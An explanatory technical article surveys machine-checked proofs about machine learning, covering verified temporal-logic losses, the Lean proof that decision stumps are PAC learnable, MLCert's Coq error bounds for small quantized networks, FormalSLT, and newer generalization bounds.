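Even stating the theorem requires a probability distribution over infinite sequences of states. Mathlib's Ionescu–Tulcea theorem constructs one from the probabilities of single steps. Zhang argues that pen-and-paper proofs in this field skip such details and are easy to get wrong, and mentions a published article whose erratum withdrew a major result.

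The formal theorems still leave out much of current practice. They cover tables and linear functions but not neural networks. In the Q-learning theorem, the program also chooses its actions by a fixed rule, while in practice the rule usually changes as the program learns.

### Turning a logical rule into a loss

The theorems so far take the loss as given. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) construct a loss from a rule about a sequence of states, such as "always stay at least 0.1 away from the point (0.4, 0.4)". They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

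In their Isabelle definition, the rule a ≤ b has the loss max(a − b, 0). "And" and "always" take the maximum of the losses of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the minimum. The total is 0 exactly when the sequence obeys the rule. Because maximum and minimum have kinks, the definition replaces them with smooth versions, such as

max_τ(a, b) = τ log(e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ))

which approaches the true maximum as τ shrinks to 0. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot proved that the smooth loss tends to 0 as τ does if and only if the sequence obeys the rule. They also defined a function for the derivative and proved it correct for every τ > 0. Isabelle then generated OCaml code for both functions, which PyTorch calls during training.

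In the experiments, a network was trained to imitate a demonstrated path of 100 points while following a rule. When the rule was to stay away from a point, the average rule loss fell from 0.0789 to 0.0239, and the learned path kept its distance. Another rule prohibited y from exceeding 0.4 until x reached 0.6. Its loss fell to 0.0207, but the learned path still rose above 0.4 slightly before x reached 0.6, because the network was also trained to match a demonstration that broke the rule.

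The size of the loss therefore does not indicate whether a path obeys its rule. With τ = 0.005, the value they used, even a path that stays far from the point has a loss of about 0.005 · log 101 ≈ 0.023, so a loss of 0.0239 was nearly as low as possible. The proofs guarantee that the loss matches the rule in the limit and that its gradient is correct, but not that training makes the loss small or that the network will follow the rule from a new starting point.

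A path can also satisfy a rule in a way the rule's author did not intend. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the system to work on tensors and optimized a path around a circle. The path sped up and crossed the circle between two time steps. It satisfied the rule because none of its points lay inside the circle. After the researchers added limits on speed and acceleration, the path curved around the circle.

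As with Certigrad, the proofs use real numbers and the code uses floating point. When τ is small, e^(a/τ) can overflow. Chevallier and colleagues therefore proved that another formula for the smooth maximum is equivalent and generated code from it. This formula overflows less often, but for a = 0, b = 4 and τ = 0.005 the printed version still computes e⁸⁰⁰, which is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number.

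### Losses without bad local minima

When a loss is not convex, training can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although better weights exist elsewhere. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, where this happens only under limited conditions. The nodes of such a network form a tree, and each node combines its inputs with a function that is linear in each input separately, such as the product xy.

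In the simplest case, the output is the product of two weights, ab, and the target is 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0, both derivatives are 0 and the loss is ½. Increasing both weights to a small number t lowers the loss to ½(1 − t²)², so the point is a saddle point, not a local minimum.

Furman and colleagues checked two theorems in Lean, using a formalization that AI models wrote. Both assume that the network can represent the target exactly and that the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs. One theorem states that a local minimum has loss 0 if its weights have the smallest sum of squares among all weights that compute the same function. The other states that wherever the gradient is 0 but the loss is not minimal, the network uses less than its full capacity, in a sense defined by the ranks of its tensors. For example, no signal passes through the network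 when a = b = 0.

These theorems do not imply that training is fast. Tree tensor networks can compute parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd), but gradient descent cannot learn every parity function in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the input size. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points may be the reason. For parity with n inputs, they found a saddle point where moving the weights by a small distance t lowers the loss by at most a constant times t^(n/2 + 1). With 32 inputs and t = 0.1, this bound is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. They proved this on paper but did not machine-check the proof.

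The networks in the paper are also far simpler than those used in practice. Each input enters the tree in only one place, whereas attention in a transformer uses the same value in many places. No node in the tree applies a ReLU. The paper gives counterexamples in which bad local minima can appear without its assumptions.

### Testing the assumptions on a small ReLU network

The earlier network v · max(0, ux), with the single example x = 1, y = 1, breaks several of these assumptions. Its loss is not convex, because it is 0 at u = v = 1 and at u = 2, v = ½ but about 0.016 halfway between them, where the output is 1.125. No single L works for all weights either. For positive u, the second derivative with respect to u is 2v², so when only u changes, the step size must be below 1 if v = 1 and below 0.01 if v = 10. At the earlier starting point u = −1, v = 1, neither gradient descent nor Adam changes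 the weights. This point is the kind of local minimum that tree tensor networks avoid under Furman and colleagues' conditions.

The data are not separable if the same input appears with two different labels. Many large networks can fit all their training examples, but the perceptron proof still does not apply to them. It requires a fixed u and fixed inputs x, and the inputs to a deep network's last layer change whenever the earlier layers do. Linear TD is similarly limited because the formula for w* requires the estimate to be linear in w.

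Users can choose shrinking step sizes, but the theorem then describes only the limit of an endless run. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot, for example, stopped training after 200 passes through the data. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and none of the convergence theorems above covers Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. If the loss is θ² and θ starts at 0.0001, a first step of 0.001 takes θ to −0.0009 and makes the loss 81 times larger. An ordinary gradient step with the same learning rate would lower the loss.

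The missing theorem matters less for a network that is already trained, because the user can run it on the training examples and count its mistakes, much as Murphy and colleagues' checker does for the perceptron. The user still needs a proof of how far that count can be from the error on new data.

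## The proof that decision stumps are PAC learnable

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined successful learning in a way that covers new data as well as the training examples. Under his definition, a learning algorithm must be probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier it produces has a true error of at most some small ε. A decision stump classifies a number by comparing it with a threshold. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) proves in Lean that decision stumps are PAC learnable.

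### The definition and its order

A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm A and a function g such that

- for all ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution D of inputs, and
- for every labeling f that some member of H reproduces without error,

the following holds: if A receives at least g(ε, δ) independent draws from D, labeled by f, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a member of H whose true error is at most ε. Labels that meet the condition on f are realizable.

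A and g come before D in this list, so neither may depend on D. One practical reason is that the user doesn't know D, so they couldn't calculate the number of examples needed if it depended on D.

The definition would also become too easy to satisfy. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and H contains every possible labeling of them. A learner that memorizes its examples and answers 0 everywhere else will reach a low error for any fixed D, given enough examples, because the total probability of the numbers it hasn't seen becomes small. But if D is uniform over a million numbers, all with the label 1, its error after 90 examples is still above 99.99%. No fixed sample size works for every D, so H is not PAC learnable.

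Someone writing the definition in Lean can make a similar mistake with the sample. *PAC Learning Criteria*, the documentation of a Lean 4 definition, warns against requiring only that the algorithm succeed for some distribution over samples. If the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100, that distribution could put all its probability on a sample that lists all 100 with their labels. Memorizing would then always work, and every class on a finite set of inputs would count as learnable. The Lean definition therefore requires the sample to consist of independent draws from D.

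### The learning rule and the number of examples

Tassarotti and colleagues describe a scientist who measures the level of a protein in patients' blood. Patients have a disease if their level is at most t, but the scientist does not know t. Each example is a patient's level xᵢ, labeled 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.

The learning algorithm returns the largest level labeled 1, or 0 if there is none. For example, if t = 5 and the levels are 2, 4 and 7, the labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the algorithm returns 4. The resulting classifier wrongly labels patients with levels between 4 and 5 as healthy and labels everyone else correctly.

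The theorem states that for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, the true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the quotient is −4.605/−0.0513 ≈ 89.8, so n = 89 is enough.

This means 90 examples, not 89, because in the Lean proof the data type with index n holds n + 1 entries, and the formula comes from solving (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ δ for n. The paper's English version of the theorem keeps the "− 1" but uses n for the number of examples, so it is off by one. For ε = δ = ½, it would require no examples.

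A sample of 89 examples can in fact be too small. Suppose 5.01% of patients have a level of exactly t and all the others are above it. With probability 0.9499⁸⁹, about 1.03%, none of the 89 examples has the label 1. The algorithm then returns 0, which has a true error of 5.01%. The Lean theorem is correct, but a reader has to look up the definition of the data type to learn how many examples the theorem requires.

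### The textbook proof and its flaw

The proof adapts an argument from several textbooks. The returned threshold is never above t, because every example with the label 1 is at most t. The classifier therefore makes mistakes only on inputs above its threshold and at most t. If inputs with the label 1 have a total probability of at most ε, the true error is at most ε for every sample.

Otherwise, in the textbook argument, we pick a point θ such that the interval from θ to t has probability exactly ε. If at least one example lands in this interval, the returned threshold is at least θ. All mistakes then lie inside the interval, so the true error is at most ε. Each example misses the interval with probability 1 − ε, so m independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 0.05 and m = 90, this is about 0.0099, just below δ = 0.01.

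However, θ may not exist. In a counterexample from Tassarotti and colleagues, D gives the values 0 and 1 with probability ½ each, t is 0.5 and ε is 0.25. An interval that ends at t has probability ½ if it contains 0 and probability 0 if it doesn't, so none has probability ¼. The same can happen whenever single values have positive probability. Every digital instrument produces such data because it can display only finitely many values.

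To repair the proof, Tassarotti and colleagues define θ as the least upper bound of all points d for which the interval from d to t has probability at least ε. They then prove two inequalities:

P(θ ≤ x ≤ t) ≥ ε and P(θ < x ≤ t) ≤ ε

The only difference between the two intervals is the point θ itself. Suppose the instrument displays whole numbers, with t = 3 and ε = 0.05:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
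|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interval from 3 to 3 has probability 0.03 and the interval from 2 to 3 has probability 0.07, so no interval ending at 3 has probability exactly 0.05. The new definition gives θ = 2. Each example has a 7% chance of being at level 2 or 3, which is more than the 5% the proof requires. Once the sample includes such an example, the returned threshold is at least 2, and the classifier can only be wrong about patients at level 3, who are 3% of the population.

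The proof of the inequality for the closed interval takes points that increase toward θ. The intervals from these points to t all have probability at least ε, and they shrink to the interval from θ to t, so that interval also has probability at least ε. The other inequality follows in the same way from points that decrease toward θ. This was the hardest part of the proof to formalize.

The textbooks use the argument for rectangles in the plane, where the learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), allow each of the four sides an error of ε/4 and find that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which is 480 for the same ε and δ. Their proof defines the edges of the side regions correctly, as does a textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, but neither work proves that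 the regions have the required probabilities. Two other textbooks, one by Kearns and Vazirani and *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), require a region with exactly the right probability.

Tassarotti and colleagues say they don't want to exaggerate these errors. The proofs can be fixed, and each book later proves the result correctly from more general theorems. The problem was also already listed in the errata for the Mohri textbook. *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for 'Understanding Machine Learning'* (van Erven, 2021), a list of corrections for a university course, includes it too. Still, the mistake shows that an error can go unnoticed by many readers even in an introductory example.

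### Why the learner must be measurable

When inputs are real numbers, assigning a probability to every set of inputs leads to technical difficulties. Probability theory therefore assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. These include all intervals and all sets built from them with countably many unions and complements.

The PAC theorem is about the probability of the set of samples for which the learner's true error is at most ε. If that set is not measurable, it has no probability and the theorem is meaningless. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true threshold t is 1, and N is a non-measurable subset of that interval. Consider a learner that gets one example x and returns the threshold 1 if x is in N and 0 otherwise. It succeeds exactly when x is in N, so its probability of success is undefined. Nobody would write such a program, but a definition that allows any function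 from samples to thresholds as a learner allows this one.

Tassarotti and colleagues therefore had to prove that their learner is a measurable function, meaning that for every measurable set of thresholds, the samples that lead to a threshold in that set form a measurable set. The proof is short, because the maximum of several numbers depends continuously on them and continuous functions are measurable. But it relies on the fact, which most texts leave out, that two definitions of the measurable sets of samples agree for real numbers. One definition builds them from open sets of whole samples, and the other from measurable sets for each entry. The two can differ for other spaces.

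The true error must also be a measurable function of the threshold. For a threshold h below t, the true error is P(x ≤ t) − P(x ≤ h). The probability P(x ≤ h) never decreases as h grows, and every such function is measurable. Mathlib did not yet contain this standard fact. Proofs of measurability make up about a quarter of the development.

The learner in the Lean proof returns a threshold, whereas in the textbook definition it returns a classifier. Thresholds are numbers, which have a standard choice of measurable sets. The set of all functions from numbers to labels has no general choice of measurable sets that makes applying a function to an input measurable.

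Another approach is to allow non-measurable learners but strengthen the requirement. Blumer and colleagues require a measurable set that contains all the failures and has probability at most δ. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) handles failures in much the same way in a Lean 4 theorem about more than two labels, so it does not need to assume that the learner's choice is measurable. The Lean definition in *PAC Learning Criteria* instead uses the smallest probability of any measurable set that contains the successes. This requirement is weaker if the set of successes isn't measurable, because a non-measurable set and its complement can both get the value 1. A proof that uses this definition should therefore also show that the set of successes is measurable.

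### The Giry monad and the parts of the proof

To state the theorem, Tassarotti and colleagues needed a formal description of a learner that receives random data. They used the Giry monad, which consists of the probability distributions on a space together with the two operations that Certigrad also uses, returning a fixed value and making one draw depend on another. The operation for dependent draws is called bind. If x comes from a distribution μ and the next draw comes from f(x), bind gives an event A the probability

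∫ f(x)(A) dμ(x)

For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1 and f(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, the probability of heads is ∫₀¹ x dx = ½. Unlike Certigrad's integral, this one needs no axioms of its own, because Mathlib defines it and proves its properties.

Formally, training draws n + 1 independent levels from D, attaches the true labels, and applies the learner. The result is a distribution over thresholds. The theorem states that a threshold drawn from this distribution has a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

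All the randomness is in the data, so the learner is an ordinary Lean function, and proving facts about it requires no probability theory. The proof uses only two such facts, both easy to prove: the returned threshold is never above t, and it is never below an example labeled 1. The measurability proofs are separate, and the argument about θ combines the results. Tassarotti and colleagues point out that this argument works for any stump learner with the same two properties, because it doesn't depend on how the learner is implemented.

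A learner that satisfies both properties for every t must return the largest level labeled 1, because it sees only the labeled examples and t could be exactly that level. The properties therefore allow different code for this rule, but not a different rule. A learner that returned the midpoint between the largest positive and the smallest negative example could return a value above t, so it would need a new argument.

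### Programs as functions of random numbers

In *Lean, machine learning, and internships*, Tristan (2019) described the stump proof as an experiment to see how far the group could get in a summer. Working with the learner as an ordinary function convinced them to treat other programs the same way. With the Giry monad, by contrast, every use of bind introduces an integral, and Lean cannot simplify a program full of integrals by running it.

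In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues therefore draw all the random numbers in advance. The program becomes a function of a list of numbers u₁, u₂, …, each uniform between 0 and 1. For instance, to toss a coin with a random bias, it sets the bias to u₁ and reports heads if u₂ is at most u₁. The probability of an event is then the probability of the set of lists that produce it. Certigrad's reparameterization also moves the parameters out of the random draws, but its purpose is to reduce the variance of gradients.

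They wrote a translator that converts programs from a small language based on the Pyro library into Lean functions and generates the proofs that these functions are measurable. People prove once that each basic operation is measurable, and the translator combines these proofs, using the fact that a composition of measurable functions is measurable.

They tested the method on a model of fair hiring. Under a rule of thumb used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate for a protected group below four fifths of the majority's rate can count as evidence of discrimination. A statistical test of this rule needs a model in which the rule holds. In their model, the majority's rate r is uniform between 0 and 1, and the protected group's rate s is uniform between 0.8r and 1. They proved that the probability of selecting a member of the protected group is at least 0.8 times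 the probability of selecting a member of the majority.

The proof compares the actual decision with an imaginary one that uses the rate 0.8r and the same random number u₄. If r is 0.5, the imaginary decision is positive when u₄ is at most 0.4. Since s is at least 0.4, the actual decision is also positive for all those values of u₄. This step compares two sets of numbers and needs no integral. The theorem covers the model used in the test, not the decisions of any real employer.

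The translation works best for programs without complicated loops. For gradient descent with random batches, the group suggests translating the gradient computation inside each step and using the Giry monad for the loop around it. They did not carry this out.

### Noise, repeated data and rounding

The stump theorem requires every label to be correct. Suppose levels are uniform between 0 and 10, t is 5, and each healthy patient has a 1% chance of being labeled 1 by mistake. With 90 examples, the chance of at least one mistake is about 36%, and a single one pushes the returned threshold above t. More data makes this worse. With 9,000 examples, about 45 healthy patients have the wrong label, the largest of their levels is probably close to 10, and the classifier diagnoses almost everyone with the disease.

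Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define agnostic PAC learnability for such cases. It allows any joint distribution over inputs and labels, and requires only that the learner's true error be at most ε above the lowest in the class. Returning the largest positive example does not meet this requirement, because the threshold 5 would still be nearly perfect here.

The examples must also be independent. If the scientist measures one patient 90 times and always gets the same level, the chance of missing the interval next to t can be as high as 95%, the same as for one example, instead of 0.95⁹⁰.

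Like most of the theorems about training, this one uses exact real numbers. Lean cannot run the learner on them, since no program can compare two arbitrary real numbers in finite time. Switching to floating-point numbers would change this learner less than it would change gradient computations, because comparing numbers and taking their maximum involve no rounding. The theorem also covers distributions on finitely many values, so it applies to recorded levels as long as the labels depend only on those recorded levels. If the true threshold is 5.03 and the instrument rounds to one decimal, patients at 5.01 and 5.04 are both recorded as 5.0 but have different labels, so no threshold fits both and the labels are no longer realizable.

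### Larger classes

The proof depends on the fact that a stump's mistakes all lie in one interval next to t. It does not extend to neural networks, which can be wrong in many unconnected regions. A general theorem of Blumer and colleagues uses the VC dimension instead of the shape of the region where mistakes occur. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. For stumps it is 1, and the theorem's formula requires 1,284 examples, while the direct proof requires 90.

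Tassarotti and colleagues left that theory for later. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a Lean 4 project, has since formalized the theory's central theorem. The stump proof is hard to reuse because it works only with Lean 3.4.2, according to its repository, *A formal proof that decisions stumps are PAC learnable*.

PAC learnability is simpler to prove for finite classes. A Lean library that Martin Zinkevich published in 2020 contains PAC theorems for such classes. These theorems do not apply to decision stumps, which have infinitely many possible thresholds, but a neural network whose weights each use a fixed number of bits belongs to a finite class.

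## Certified accuracy bounds for trained networks

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) used Coq to prove a bound on the true error that holds for any finite hypothesis class, regardless of the training method. They applied the bound to neural networks trained in TensorFlow and described their system, MLCert, as the first to build runnable learned models with generalization guarantees checked in a proof assistant.

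### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Suppose someone picks a classifier before looking at the data and then runs it on m independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²m).

To prove this, let S be the number of correct answers and let q = p + ε. For any s > 0, independence makes the average of e^(sS) equal to (1 − p + pe^s)^m. A quantity that is never negative reaches c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so

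P(S ≥ qm) ≤ ((1 − p + pe^s)/e^(sq))^m

The best choice of s turns the right side into e^(−m·kl(q, p)), where

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

is the relative entropy of two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q, p) is at least 2(q − p)², which is 2ε², and Hoeffding's inequality follows.

Training picks a classifier after looking at the data, so this argument does not apply to the classifier it picks. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on the same 10 examples. Each gets all 10 right with probability 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one does is about 62%. Someone who keeps the best of them will probably see a perfect score from a classifier whose true accuracy is 50%.

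The union bound handles this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any classifier in H has a measured accuracy more than ε above its true accuracy is therefore at most

|H| · e^(−2ε²m)

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

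If the parameters take B bits in total, |H| is at most 2^B and ln|H| is at most 0.693 · B.

### How MLCert represents networks and training

Because Coq requires every function to terminate, Bagnall and Stewart define each output of a network as a tree. A tree is an input, a ReLU applied to a smaller tree, or a weighted sum of smaller trees. Evaluating a tree only requires evaluating the smaller trees inside it, so evaluation always terminates. A network with ten outputs is a collection of ten trees that share most of their branches.

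The bound depends on the number of possible networks, which is hard to determine when networks are represented as trees. MLCert therefore stores the weights in a separate record with fixed dimensions, whose possible values are easy to count, and builds the trees from that record.

Using fewer bits per weight makes the hypothesis class smaller. A 2-bit weight has only four possible values, so each layer has two 16-bit numbers that shift and scale those values to a useful range. All the weights in a layer share these two numbers, so they add few bits to the total. During training, TensorFlow simulates the low-precision weights but computes with 32-bit numbers.

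In the Coq theorem, training is a variable that stands for any function from training sets to weights. Bagnall and Stewart need no other assumptions about it because the union bound covers every network the function could return. The starting weights can be random, since the bound holds for every random seed. Even if a network is trained with wrong gradients and has poor training accuracy, MLCert's bound still correctly limits how much worse it does on new examples than on its training set.

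The theorem concerns a short probabilistic program that draws m examples from D, applies the training function, and keeps only the runs in which training accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε. The total probability of these runs is at most |H| · e^(−2ε²m), for every D and every ε > 0. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the true accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1. The second assumption does not weaken the result, because a classifier that is always right cannot score above its true accuracy, and one that is always wrong scores 0 with probability 1.

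A second theorem covers accuracy measured on a holdout set, which contains test examples not used in training. The weights are fixed before the holdout set is used, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the factor |H| disappears.

### The results on handwritten digits

Bagnall and Stewart trained two networks on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, with 240,000 training and 40,000 test images of digits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units. They set δ to one in a billion:

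| Weights | Total size | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 bits | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 bits | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The 2-bit network has 784 · 10 weights in its first layer and 10 · 10 in its second. At 2 bits each they take 15,880 bits, and the four shift and scale numbers add 64. So ln|H| is 15,944 · 0.693 ≈ 11,052, ln(1/δ) is about 21, and

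ε = √(11,073/480,000) ≈ 0.152

Subtracting this from 0.925 gives 0.773. For the 16-bit network, ε is about 0.43. That network is more accurate, but its guarantee from training data is much worse because its class is much larger.

On the test data, ε = √(20.7/80,000) ≈ 0.016 for both networks. The 2-bit network would need about 21 million training examples to get the same ε from training data. Both training bounds are far too pessimistic, since training and test accuracy differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

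Some of the looseness in the holdout bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is loosest when the accuracy is close to 0 or 1. Using kl directly would raise the accuracy guaranteed by the 16-bit network's test result from 94% to about 95%.

Coq checked the theorem that supplies ε, but an unverified program fed images to the network and counted the correct answers. A mistake in that count would carry over into the guaranteed accuracy.

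### Why the bound fails for large networks

A bound is called vacuous if it allows an error of 100% or more, and a bound that allows as many mistakes as random guessing is hardly more useful. The finite-class bound gives ε < 1 only if the network has fewer than about 2.9 bits of parameters per training example. The 16-bit EMNIST network has 0.53 bits per example, but most modern networks have far more.

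A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. For ε = 0.1 it would need

m ≈ 0.693 · 1.6 × 10¹⁰/(2 · 0.1²) ≈ 5.5 × 10¹¹

independent examples, or 550 billion. Large language models do train on that many tokens (words or parts of words), but the tokens in a text depend on each other, so they do not count as independent examples.

Bounds based on other measures of a network's size can be even worse. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a bound based on the size of the weights for two ordinary image classifiers. The upper bound on the error was about 3 × 10⁸ percent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Another bound, which divides the inputs into regions, gave 87% and 91%, compared with an error of 90% for random guessing.

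### What MLCert assumes and whether it is worth proving

MLCert assumes two standard textbook results, Pinsker's inequality and Gibbs's inequality (relative entropy is never negative). It also takes as axioms the types and operations for vectors and floating-point numbers, and the number of values each type has. These counts determine |H|, so a count that was too low would make ε too small. The code repository, OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), keeps the main axioms in a separate file, which makes them easier to review. It requires Coq 8.8, and its code last changed in March 2021.

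Bagnall and Stewart list several situations that the theorems do not cover. An attacker could poison the training data, so that the sample no longer reflects D. Interference with the sampling could make the examples dependent. The distribution could also shift after deployment. For example, if the network learned from neat handwriting and users write messily, a guarantee of 94% does not apply to them.

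Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set. One reason Bagnall and Stewart give for proving a bound instead is that it can be computed from the training data, which frees the test examples for training when data are scarce. They acknowledge that this helps only for very small hypothesis classes. Even with all 280,000 EMNIST images as training data, a class would have to fit into about 180 bits, or 90 two-bit weights, to match the ε of the 40,000-image test set.

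Their argument about misuse of test sets is better. The holdout theorem requires that nobody used the test set to choose the weights, and people often break this rule without noticing when they try many networks and report the best. A developer who counts the networks tried can correct for this, however. Choosing among 1,000 networks on the EMNIST test set multiplies the failure probability by 1,000, but offsetting that raises ε only from 0.016 to 0.019.

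They also point out that other people can check a Coq proof themselves, and that an accuracy bound can serve as the specification of a network inside a larger verified system. In their example, one might use a bound on the error of a network in a car's brake controller to prove that the car stops safely with high probability. That proof would also have to account for dependence between the network's errors, because a braking car meets a series of very similar situations, so one mistake makes another more likely.

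### FormalSLT

FormalSLT, a Lean 4 library by Robert Sneiderman, covers much more of learning theory than MLCert. *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (2026), the documentation for version 0.1, reports 33,427 lines without `sorry` or axioms beyond Lean's standard three. FormalSLT therefore proves its probability inequalities, whereas MLCert assumes some of them.

One of FormalSLT's main results extends the finite-class bound to repeated checks. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who checks the accuracy after every example and stops when it looks good, which is another way of picking the best of many results. FormalSLT proves a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold simultaneously for every sample size and every classifier in the class.

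The proof applies the union bound to sample sizes as well as classifiers, so the developer may look at the results as often as they like. For example, one can assign sample size n a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)), since these probabilities sum to δ over all n. For a single classifier, 40,000 test examples and δ = 10⁻⁹, this split raises ε from 0.016 to 0.023.

Version 0.4.0 of FormalSLT includes a worked example that scores two predictors on the same data stream. At each reporting time, the user selects the predictor with the lower loss so far. The loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. After 8,224 observations, the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.073268 on the selected predictor's average risk. Always predicting ½ would score 0.25. The bound applies to the period already observed, and predicting future risk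 would need further assumptions.

AI agents wrote much of the library. *From Agents to Axioms*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, describes a run of almost 62 hours in May 2026 in which agents submitted 67 sets of changes, of which 60 were accepted. The project treats every submission as untrusted, so each one must compile in Lean and pass an automatic check of its axioms.

Version 0.1 lists a generalization theorem for neural networks as something it does not prove, and the results announced for version 0.4.0 do not include one. The finite-class theorem would apply to a network with 2-bit weights, but someone would have to define the network in Lean, count its possible weights and connect the two, as Bagnall and Stewart did in Coq.

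### Charging for the length of a description

The newer bounds for deep networks have proofs on paper, not in a proof assistant. Many of them modify the union bound so that it does not treat all networks alike. Before seeing the data, one gives each network h a share P(h) of the failure probability, with all shares adding up to at most 1. Requiring e^(−2ε²m) = δ · P(h) gives

ε(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

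Equal shares give the earlier formula. One can instead choose a code for networks and set P(h) to 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits the code uses to describe h. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1. A network with a billion parameters then gets a good bound if its description is short.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this for a language model with 4 billion parameters. They train a base model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Because the base model is fixed, only the change to it needs to be described. They first train a large update, then teach a second copy of the model to imitate the result with very few adjustable numbers, and round each of those numbers to one of five values. By their formula, with 456,285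 math problems, an update of 6,000 bits lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 7.6 percentage points.

The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11% of the trained model's measured accuracy in all four domains tested, and 9 to 51% above the base model's. The bound assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that the base model was fixed before the training tasks were drawn. The second assumption would be false if the base model had already learned from some of those tasks.

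PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to infinite classes. They apply to a random network, for example one with noise added to its weights, and become looser as the relative entropy between its distribution and one chosen in advance grows. FormalSLT contains PAC-Bayes theorems, but they are not stated specifically for neural networks. Such bounds can be tight on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with more complicated mathematics.

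The tightness of an error bound depends heavily on the choice of distribution. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports results for a 4.2-million-parameter MNIST network with a test error of 0.82%. A classical bound based on distributions over weights limits the network's error to 946.8%, while a new bound based on distributions over data limits it to 8.78%.

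### Bounds for the original network

Compression and noise change the network, so a bound on the changed network may not apply to the one people use. Bazinet and colleagues address this with a surrogate, a second network whose error is easier to bound. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's true error is therefore at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability that they disagree. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels.

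Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the same inequality twice. They split the training data into five parts, train a network on four of them, and use the fifth to test a rule that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbors, measured in the network's last hidden layer. They then add three rates: how often the rule is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often that network disagrees with the final one, trained on all five parts. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowing for sampling error raises the total to 12.4%.

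| Classifier | Data | Test error | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% | Göring and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Bazinet and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Göring and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% | Göring and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbors on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model | ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% | Göring and colleagues |

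These numbers are far better than those from counting parameters, but mostly because the methods rely on held-out data. The ImageNet result is a holdout bound for the nearest-neighbor rule. Bazinet and colleagues' best surrogate was a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Göring and colleagues describe their proof as close to the holdout tradition.

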